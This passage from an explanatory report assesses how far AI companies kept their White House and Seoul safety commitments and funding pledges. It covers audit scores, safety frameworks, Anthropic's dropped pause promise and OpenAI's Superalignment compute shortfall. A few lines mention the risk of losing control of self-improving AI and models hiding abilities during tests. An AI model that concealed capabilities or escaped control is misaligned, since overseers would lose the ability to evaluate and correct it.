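| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

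Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 24 points higher than those that signed in September. The two extra months hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. The six highest scorers were the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety.

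Scores varied just as much between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on capabilities, limitations and risks | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming (testing a model by attacking it) | 35% |
| Helping to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
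| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top figure overstates how well the companies did, because half of them made no audio or image models and earned most of these points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

The two figures for model weights differ because the paper gives Palantir zero in the abstract but full marks in the detailed scores. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published no evidence of keeping this promise. They may still have protected their weights, since companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

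Companies did best where keeping the promise required little of them. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also promotes their products. All 16 earned a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they belonged to a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute had set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Downs and colleagues would predict this pattern for promises without sanctions.

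The scores depend partly on judgment. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 marks (75.6%), and the whole team then settled the rest. Each mark had two possible values and about half were positive, so random marking would have produced agreement about half the time. The actual rate was roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. Much of the difficulty came from the wording of the promises. Meta, for instance, received the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations, but another scorer could reasonably have withheld it because encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

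Wang and colleagues measured compliance, not effectiveness. They looked for evidence dating back to the beginning of 2023, before any company had signed, so a company could earn points for what it was already doing.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 needs much less interpretation. METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks which companies have published one. The December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that 16 companies made the Seoul commitments at the summit and four joined later. It lists 12 of the 20 as having published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

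According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six companies had not published a frontier AI safety policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI. Of the remaining two, IBM instead published a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The number of companies with published frameworks stalled after the deadline. METR counted twelve in March 2025, and a year later Williams and Freund's commentary for the research organisation GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, gave the same number. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral has undertaken to give the European Commission a framework by signing the EU's code of practice, but a confidential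 copy would not fulfil a promise to publish.

Three of the twelve companies with frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had them before signing in Seoul, as the first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) recorded. At most nine of the 20 companies, then, published because they had signed. Google DeepMind published its framework only four days before the companies announced their commitments, so preparations for the summit may have hurried it along.

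Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, three of the nine, all released their frameworks in the first days of February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. They might have written them eventually without the commitment, since European rules were on the way, but the commitment probably explains why they did so that month. This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that a summit commitment changed what companies did, although it changed only the timing of publication.

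The compliance rate also depends on what counts as a framework. The Seoul commitments called for risk thresholds and a promise to halt if a company cannot keep a model's risks below them. In December 2025, METR recorded which of these elements each document contained.

| What the company had published by December 2025 | Companies | Share of the 20 signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Any document in response, including IBM's and Samsung's | 14 | 70% |
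| A safety framework by METR's definition | 12 | 60% |
| A framework with capability thresholds | 9 | 45% |
| A framework with thresholds and with conditions for halting both deployment and development | 6 | 30% |

The six companies in the last row are Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most signatories kept their commitments under the loosest reading, but only a minority did under the strictest.

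### SaferAI's grades for the frameworks

METR recorded only whether an element was present. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded how fully the same twelve documents set out established risk management practices. They worked for SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, and used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria were grouped under four equally weighted headings: risk identification (how a company finds dangers), analysis (how it sets limits and measures risk against them), treatment (its safeguards) and governance (who decides and who checks).

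| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
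| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

A company could fully keep its Seoul commitments and still score poorly, so these percentages are not compliance rates. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, and much of it goes beyond what the companies promised in Seoul. No company, for example, stated the probability of a disaster that it would accept. The percentages also don't show whether the processes would work, since a company can score well for defining a threshold that it has set too high.

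Companies could meet more of the standard by adopting provisions that already exist. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest for governance, where the best provisions would earn 75% and the median company scores 20%. Appointing an executive responsible for risk or involving internal auditors requires no scientific breakthrough, yet the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

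The grades cover what companies wrote, which they don't always follow. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Grok 4's cybersecurity test results also exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

#### How Meta got 21%

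The SaferAI researchers scored each criterion as 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Meta's framework received 75% for describing the risks it will not tolerate, because it lists specific outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. It received 10% for expressing that tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, because Meta only hoped that research would make such estimates possible.

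Meta received 50% on the criterion about stopping development. The company wrote that it will stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. But a model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor's model already offers an attacker the same help, Meta's model arguably does not uniquely enable the catastrophe, so Meta could continue development.

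The researchers then took a weighted average of the marks under each heading, which gave Meta 23% for identification, 27% for analysis, 20% for treatment and 15% for governance. These four scores average 21%.

Another scorer could have reached different results at several points. The stopping rule might get 10 or 25% from someone who thinks the word "uniquely" defeats its purpose, or 75% from someone impressed by the plain "will stop". xAI also received 50% here, although it wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, and the scoring rules penalise such discretionary wording.

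The ranking also depends on how the headings are weighted. If safeguards count twice as much as each other heading, Meta's total is (23 + 27 + 2 × 20 + 15) / 5 = 21% and Google DeepMind's is (22 + 21 + 2 × 27 + 12) / 5 = 21.8%, so Google DeepMind overtakes Meta. The gap is larger among scorers who also count research and actual testing. Stelling and colleagues noted that AI Lab Watch, an independent tracker of companies' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A difference of a point or two between companies therefore means little, but Anthropic and OpenAI would stay ahead of Cohere under almost any choice of weights.

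### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers more of what companies do. The institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Five companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

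The institute had published two editions the year before, so readers can follow most of the companies over time. The first column of scores comes from the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the second from the winter edition (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
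| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

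Anthropic's score barely changed in a year, while its models became far more capable. The steady score may mean that its precautions kept pace, or that the reviewers did not raise their expectations. Some of the other changes in scores are probably noise. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then fell by more than half, without the company ever publishing a safety framework. The institute also changed its indicators slightly between editions and added a reviewer to the panel.

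The reviewers' findings on testing are more relevant to the Seoul promises than the grades are. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model makes people better at causing serious harm. Hardly any had an independent expert review its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after a period of "broad internal use". The Seoul companies had promised to assess risks before deployment. Whether OpenAI's sequence kept that promise depends on whether use by a company's own staff counts as deployment.

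### Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause

A company can also rewrite a promise before having to keep it. An auditor who looks only for broken promises would miss this, so revisions need to be examined separately.

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 the company issued version 3.0 without that promise. It gave two reasons, which Williams and Freund summarise:

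- If Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead, and it would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier.
- The old policy rewarded the company for not noticing danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

The first reason is the prisoner's dilemma from a participant's point of view. The second is an admission that a threshold works badly when the company that would bear the consequences also decides whether its model has crossed it, as is the case for every company that signed the Seoul commitments.

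Anthropic's old promise had exceptions. The 2023 version let the company loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. That clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

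In place of the promise, Anthropic committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, including some models it uses only internally. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as "no hard commitments". It kept its existing safeguards and promised to match a competitor's better ones if the cost is comparable. It turned the strictest security standard in the old plan into a recommendation for the whole industry.

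Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it would not keep. Their argument is a fair defense of the February decision, but it implies that the earlier promise had little force when it mattered most. They also note that Anthropic still judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports, and that outsiders review the reports only in narrow circumstances.

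The earlier policy had some effect. Holden Karnofsky, who led its revision at Anthropic, described how much work the company had put into the safeguards that the old version required for its current models. If his account is right, the policy led Anthropic to take demanding steps until the next one looked too demanding to take alone.

It is debatable whether the revision broke the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, as the commitments require of companies that alter their approach. But its framework no longer contains a general promise to halt, which was the strictest part of the commitments.

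OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some made their restraint depend on what competitors do. These three companies and Anthropic are among the six that had the full set of Seoul elements in December 2025, so six is now probably too high. Revision has also become routine. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them from February 2026 or later.

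Composite grades can hide such a loss. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel's average grade for Anthropic's framework rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026, even though Anthropic had dropped the promise by then. Reviewers credited the framework's detailed risk tiers and the outside checks on whether the company follows its own procedures. SaferAI's 34% grade applies to the version that Anthropic has since replaced.

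The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher about existential safety, meaning how well a company is prepared for extreme risks from future AI. Several accused Anthropic and OpenAI of hurrying to build AI that improves itself, at the risk of permanently losing control of it, and one called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". Both companies received a D+ in this area, the highest grade given. This is compatible with Anthropic ranking first or second in every audit, because the rankings compare companies' published practices with each other, while these reviewers were judging whether the practices are good enough.

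### What outside auditors can and cannot judge

All these studies favour companies that publish a lot. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It did not grade what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. A careful company that discloses little can score below a careless one that publishes well-written policies, and outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

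The auditors also have positions of their own. METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, before it began counting them. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which it ranked third, ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It also signed the Paris Call as a civil-society organisation. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement it organised in October 2025, which opposes building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company that disagrees with the statement on principle therefore loses credit.

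The scores still have some value despite these limitations. Stelling and colleagues disclosed their work for G42. They also published a reason for each of their 780 marks, as Wang and colleagues did for their 480, so a sceptical reader can redo the scoring. The institute publishes its evidence but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, which makes disagreements on its panel harder to examine.

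### Signatories and non-signatories

No study compares companies that signed with similar companies that did not. The July 2026 index allows a rough comparison, because two of its nine companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed the Seoul commitments.

| Group | Companies | Average index score |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 2.32 |
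| Signed in Seoul and published one later | Meta, xAI | 0.99 |
| Signed in Seoul and published none | Mistral, Z.ai | 0.61 |
| Did not sign | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | 0.67 |

The seven signatories average 1.45, more than twice the score of the two non-signatories. But the three companies that had frameworks before the summit account for most of that lead. Signatories that never published a framework scored no higher than the non-signatories, even though signing in Seoul is one of the 37 indicators. With two companies in most groups, the averages are only weak evidence that the companies that signed were already careful and that signing alone had little effect.

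According to METR's list, none of the three Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) published a framework, and neither did Alibaba or DeepSeek, which did not join. Among these companies, signing therefore made no visible difference to whether they published one.

However, Alibaba and DeepSeek were among 17 Chinese companies that signed a domestic set of safety commitments in December 2024, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The signatories promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Chinese regulators also require security assessments before a company opens many generative AI services to the public. The two companies therefore show what happens without the Seoul commitments, but not without any commitments.

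The White House pledges allow a better test because companies joined in three waves. Researchers could use archived web pages to score all 16 signatories, and developers that never signed, every few months from early 2023. If the pledges changed behavior, each group's score should rise soon after it signed, and faster than the scores of companies that had not yet signed. Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, at the end of 2024, after all 16 had signed.

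## Money promised for safety research and money delivered

Money is easier to trace than most of the conduct that auditors of AI companies try to judge. A grant's recipient can confirm that it arrived, and a government has to account to its parliament for what it spends. Budgets therefore help to show how much a signatory was willing to pay for a goal it had endorsed, but not whether the research was good or whether the signatory would have funded it without a declaration.

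Before a pledge funds any research, the funder has to budget the money, award it to a named recipient and pay it out, often in installments over several years. The amount can shrink or fall to zero at each step, and headlines usually give the pledged amount.

### Sums announced beside the declarations

No international declaration on advanced AI is known to commit its signatories to spending a specific sum on safety research. In the UK government's text of the Bletchley declaration, countries resolved to support a network of research on frontier AI safety but did not settle who would pay for it. Six months later, leaders of ten countries and the EU repeated the idea in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They shared an "ambition" to develop such a network and said their next steps "may include" shared technical resources,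 but they set no budget.

The Paris summit of February 2025 came closest to promising money for safety research. According to the version of its statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), "founding members" had launched a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support projects in areas such as auditing, computing and financing. Current AI, the foundation concerned, separately announced the amount, an initial $400 million.

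Journalists have sometimes credited a summit with money that came from one country. *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024) listed research grants among the major breakthroughs in Seoul. But according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced those grants on behalf of the UK alone on the summit's second day. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a joint statement that same day, but the British government's account of it, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, mentions no research money.

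Ministers and companies save announcements for summits because a summit gives them an audience and a date. They also do this at events outside the summit series. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains in San Francisco in late 2026, alongside a proposed $250 million fund whose financing is still unclear.

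The main pledges with a stated amount came from single governments, companies and foundations, or from small groups of them.

| Date | Who pledged | Amount and period | Form | Purpose | Known delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Four AI companies and several philanthropists (AI Safety Fund) | Over $10 million, no fixed period | Cash | Independent research on testing frontier models | First round of grants opened in 2024 |
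| May 2024 | UK government | Up to £8.5 million, no fixed period | Cash | Protecting society and infrastructure from AI risks | 20 grants from a first phase of £4 million |
| November 2024 | Members of the network of AI safety institutes, with foundations | Over $11 million, partly over four years | Cash | Research on AI-generated ("synthetic") content | No joint account known |
| February 2025 | France, other governments, foundations and companies (Current AI) | $400 million to start | Mostly cash | AI in the public interest, of which safety is a part | Total paid not known |
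| 2025 | UK government (Challenge Fund) | £5 million | Cash | Research on AI misuse and on protecting critical systems | Total paid not known |
| June 2025 | UK government (AI Security Institute) | £240 million from 2026/27 to 2029/30, after £66 million in 2025/26 | Budget for staff, computing and grants | Testing models and researching safeguards | Over 100 technical staff; over 30 models tested |
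| July 2025 | UK institute, with other governments, companies and foundations (Alignment Project) | £27 million by early 2026 | Cash, with some cloud computing | Making AI systems safer and more predictable | 60 grants awarded in eight countries |
| October 2026 | Nvidia | $250 million over five years | Computing | Safety of AI agents and open models | Suppliers and terms unsettled in mid-October |

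### What happened to the British money

The United Kingdom accounts for half of the rows and has the best records. Its largest pledge is the budget of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The Bletchley declaration can't explain this funding, because the government had announced £100 million for the institute's predecessor in April 2023, six months before the summit.

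The June 2025 Spending Review, which set British departments' budgets for several years, gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The responsible department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), plans to spread this over four years at £60 million a year. That is 9 percent less than the £66 million the institute had in 2025/26, a sum that DSIT had presented as "continued investment". If prices rise by 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about 16 percent less than £66 million did in 2025/26.

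DSIT said in a footnote that the money was meant to "maintain current operations". The department's total research budget was due to grow in real terms over the same period. The institute has to test models that become more capable every few months, so a flat budget probably means covering less of the field, unless testing gets cheaper.

Those figures are plans, and DSIT warned that actual spending might not match them. In 2024–25 the department as a whole spent £735.5 million less than its estimate, according to the National Audit Office (2025), which audits British public spending. That underspend doesn't mean the institute was short of money. According to the department's annual report, published in July (DSIT, 2026), the institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff and tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, so it evidently spent a good part of its budget on this work.

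The Seoul grants are a smaller and clearer case. Donelan promised "up to" £8.5 million. *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the government's press release when the programme opened, says the government planned to spend £4 million in a first phase, on about 20 projects of up to £200,000 each, with the rest to follow "in due course". The AI Security Institute then chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications. Granted AI, a site that tracks research funding, lists those projects as under way. At most £4 million, or 47 percent of the £8.5 million, is therefore known to have been awarded.

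The government also opened a £5 million Challenge Fund in 2025, with the same limit of £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The sum is close to the £4.5 million still undelivered from the Seoul pledge. The government has kept that pledge if the Challenge Fund counts as the missing second phase, but is only halfway there if the fund is a separate commitment. The second reading is more natural, as the two programmes have different names, although their subjects overlap. Still, a government can easily use one budget line to satisfy two announcements, so auditors of pledges ask which budget line the money comes from.

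The UK institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, and the fund had grown to £27 million by the time it announced its first awards. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reported more than 800 applications from 42 countries for 60 grants, which works out at an average of £450,000 each. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes also contributed, according to Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*.

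All four companies had promised in Seoul to prioritise research on societal risks. Their contributions were consistent with that promise, but it set no minimum amount, so a contribution of £5,000 would have been consistent with it too.

The two British grant programmes each funded fewer than 8 percent of applications, so there was evidently no shortage of willing researchers. Only the reviewers could judge how many of the rejected proposals deserved funding.

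The money that the network of institutes pledged in November 2024 for research on synthetic content is harder to trace, because the total of more than $11 million combined separate promises. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years. The US development agency USAID had set aside $3.8 million for safe AI in partner countries, including work on synthetic content, but the Trump administration dismantled the agency in 2025. It is unclear whether USAID had paid out any of the money by then. No member of the network was obliged to make up for another's withdrawal.

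### Nvidia's $250 million in computing

In October 2026 Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, made the largest company pledge in the table. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised British researchers computing worth $250 million. Over five years that is $50 million a year, or about £37 million at the exchange rate Cummings used. This is large by the field's standards, equal to 62 percent of the UK institute's annual budget.

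EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that researchers will receive the $50 million a year as capacity on other companies' machines, not as grants. British cloud companies are to provide it, but a day after the announcement Nvidia had not settled which companies or on what terms.

How much research $50 million of computing supports depends on the price Nvidia puts on it. If Nvidia counts an hour on one advanced chip as $2.50, the pledge covers 20 million chip-hours a year, enough to run about 2,300 chips day and night. At $5 an hour, it covers half as many. Computing has also tended to get cheaper, so a fixed dollar sum could buy much more in 2031 than in 2026. Nvidia could instead deliver the same number of chips throughout and value them at their original price.

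The pledge probably costs Nvidia less than $250 million. The company has recently kept more than 70 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs. If it supplies chips for the programme and values them at the selling price, its own cost could be under a third of that value, although electricity, buildings and the cloud companies' fees would add to it. The benefit to researchers may be larger than Nvidia's expense, because the computing is worth its rental price to anyone who would otherwise have had to rent the machines.

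The pledged computing also can't pay salaries, so a group without money for staff gains little from it. The recipients include the Oxford-led laboratory BOLD, the SOFAIR project led by University College London, and Imperial College London, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). Universities like these often have able researchers but too few chips to study large models, and the offer removes that obstacle. The news agency APA reports, in trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026), that much of the planned work consists of testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and finding ways to reduce the risks they pose. This testing needs a lot of computing because each agent may run for hours and researchers have to repeat every test many times.

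At the same time, Nvidia announced planned investments in five British start-ups, including one that works on neurodegenerative diseases and another that works on error correction for quantum computers. These investments are not part of the $250 million and have little to do with AI safety, so they do not count as safety money.

Nvidia made its pledge two weeks after signing the White House's Joint Commitment, which is not known to require any such spending, and less than four weeks before the Paris Call, which it did not sign. Neither agreement is a good explanation for the pledge. Huang's stated reason was that "AI capability and safety must advance together", and the company also has commercial reasons, because researchers who learn to work on its chips tend to keep using them.

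### The pledges beside the industry's spending

The pledges in the table add up to about $1.1 billion at face value. This overstates the money promised for safety research, because Current AI's $400 million is mostly for other purposes, and some of the British grants probably came out of the institute's own budget and may be counted twice. Without Current AI, the total is about $735 million.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned roughly $650 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it for AI data centres, according to press tallies of their February forecasts. The $1.1 billion in promises running from 2023 to 2031 equals about 0.17 percent of that one year's planned spending.

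A yearly comparison is fairer and gives a smaller share. If Current AI spreads its first $400 million over five years and the Alignment Project pays all its grants within one year, the main pledges provide about $250 million a year, or 0.04 percent.

These percentages exaggerate the imbalance in some respects. Data centres often cost more than research, and the four companies use them to serve customers as well as to develop models. The pledges also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which they rarely disclose but which may be far more than everything in the table. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, promised $25 billion for health research and what it called AI resilience, far more than any other pledge. But the foundation did not specify when it would spend the money or how it would divide it, so the amount meant for safety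 is unknown.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing

OpenAI had made a much more exact promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date", over four years, to a new team called Superalignment. The team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

Within a year OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the 20 percent. Florida has since alleged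 in court that the share for safety was 1 to 2 percent.

How far OpenAI fell short of its promise depends on the phrase "secured to date". Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023. It then owed the team 20 units, perhaps 5 in each of the four years. If its total later grew tenfold, to 1,000 units, even all 20 units at once would have been only 2 percent of the company's computing. Florida's figure could therefore be accurate even if OpenAI had fully kept its promise. Readers who remembered the headline as "20 percent of OpenAI's computing" would have expected 200 units.

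Fortune's account is more damaging because it covers the first ten months, when the total had had less time to grow, and because managers reportedly refused specific requests. OpenAI could reply that the four years run until July 2027 and that it might have intended to provide most of the computing towards the end. That became hard to argue after it disbanded the team. OpenAI could also count the computing its other safety groups use, but it is not known to have published a breakdown that would let anyone check.

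The evidence is limited because most of Fortune's sources were anonymous and Leike had left OpenAI after disagreeing with its leaders. But he led the team that was supposed to receive the computing power, and he complained under his own name. OpenAI more likely than not fell well short of its promise.

OpenAI also made this promise without any government or competitor, so nobody outside the company had a right to the figures. A joint declaration could have included a duty to report them. The Seoul companies, which met the week after Leike resigned, committed no specific amount to research. After what had just happened to OpenAI's pledge, a company's lawyers would have had good reason to avoid naming a figure.

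### The call for a third of research budgets

On 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened, 25 scholars called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They made the request in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper in the journal Science. The scholars included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Chinese and Western scientists had asked for the same minimum at a meeting in England in October 2023.

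The scholars argue that companies are racing to make AI more capable, while they estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of publications on AI concern safety. Some of the work needed is basic science, such as finding out how a model reaches its answers or how to test for an ability that a model is hiding. This research may take years, and a company can't buy it at short notice once a dangerous model exists. If a company spent one third of its AI research budget on safety, it would spend half as much on safety as on capabilities, which the scholars consider comparable.

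No major company or government is known to have adopted the target. Britain is probably the most generous public funder of AI safety relative to its AI budget, and its spending gives a rough idea of how far governments are from the target. The Spending Review set aside £2 billion for the government's plan to expand the use of AI, and £240 million of that, or 12 percent, went to the institute. The £2 billion also pays for things other than research, such as computing facilities.

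The most serious difficulty is deciding what counts as safety research. Training a model from people's ratings of its answers began partly as safety research into teaching machines goals that are hard to write down. It also made chatbots pleasant to use, and companies now do it for commercial reasons. Making models resist attacks protects the public and also makes them easier to sell to banks. Richard Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a company can appear to make progress on safety just by building a more capable model.

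A company under pressure to reach the target could therefore relabel work it was already doing. For example, a company that spends $9 billion a year on AI research, including $300 million on projects solely for safety, has a safety share of 3.3 percent. If it also counts the $2.7 billion it already spends on ordinary work to make its models follow instructions, the share rises to 33.3 percent.

The share of resources that a company reports spending on safety also depends on the unit. Training runs use most of a developer's computing, whereas some safety research needs many people and few chips. A company could have a third of its researchers working on safety, give them 3 percent of its computing, and honestly report either number. A target for money would cover both staff and computing, but it would favour expensive projects over cheap ones. If the whole industry moved to one third within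 a year, it would also need far more trained safety researchers than exist. However, the large number of applications for British grants suggests that many scientists would switch subjects if they could.

Supporters of the target can accept these objections and still want a numerical commitment. Tax authorities also struggle to define research, yet they grant credits for it every year under rules that auditors apply. A narrower target would be easier to check. For example, a company could promise 3 percent of its research budget in grants to outside groups it doesn't control, and the recipients could confirm the payments. But this target would exclude the company's own safety teams, which have the best access to its models.

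### Climate finance and NATO's 2 percent

Governments made two older funding pledges outside any treaty, and researchers can track the money from both over a decade or more.

In the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, rich countries set a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer countries deal with climate change. The accord was not a treaty, and the conference only "took note" of it, although the parties formally adopted the goal a year later. By the OECD's count, the total was $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021. It passed the goal in 2022, two years late, at $115.9 billion.

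Poorer countries and campaigners dispute even that, because rich countries provided most of the public money as loans and counted them at face value. A $100 million loan that is repaid with interest counts as $100 million towards the goal, though the borrower may gain only what it saves compared with a more expensive bank loan. Oxfam estimated that the true value of the 2022 total was no more than $35 billion. The value of the computing Nvidia pledged likewise depends on whether one counts the list price, Nvidia's cost or the recipient's benefit.

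NATO's members agreed in Wales in September 2014 that those spending less than 2 percent of national income on defense would "aim to move towards" that level within a decade. This wording is as weak as most of the wording in the AI declarations. Only three members met the guideline in 2014, and fewer than ten did in 2021. The number rose quickly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and in 2025 NATO expected every member with armed forces to reach 2 percent.

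Both pledges set a numerical target, and an international organisation regularly published the results of each. The $100 billion climate finance goal was collective, with no agreed shares, so each government could blame the others when the total fell short. NATO's 2 percent target applied to each member separately, and its yearly tables show which countries are below it. NATO members also report under a common definition of defense spending. That definition is broad enough to include soldiers' pensions, but it leaves less room for dispute than climate finance reporting, where donors largely chose their own methods.

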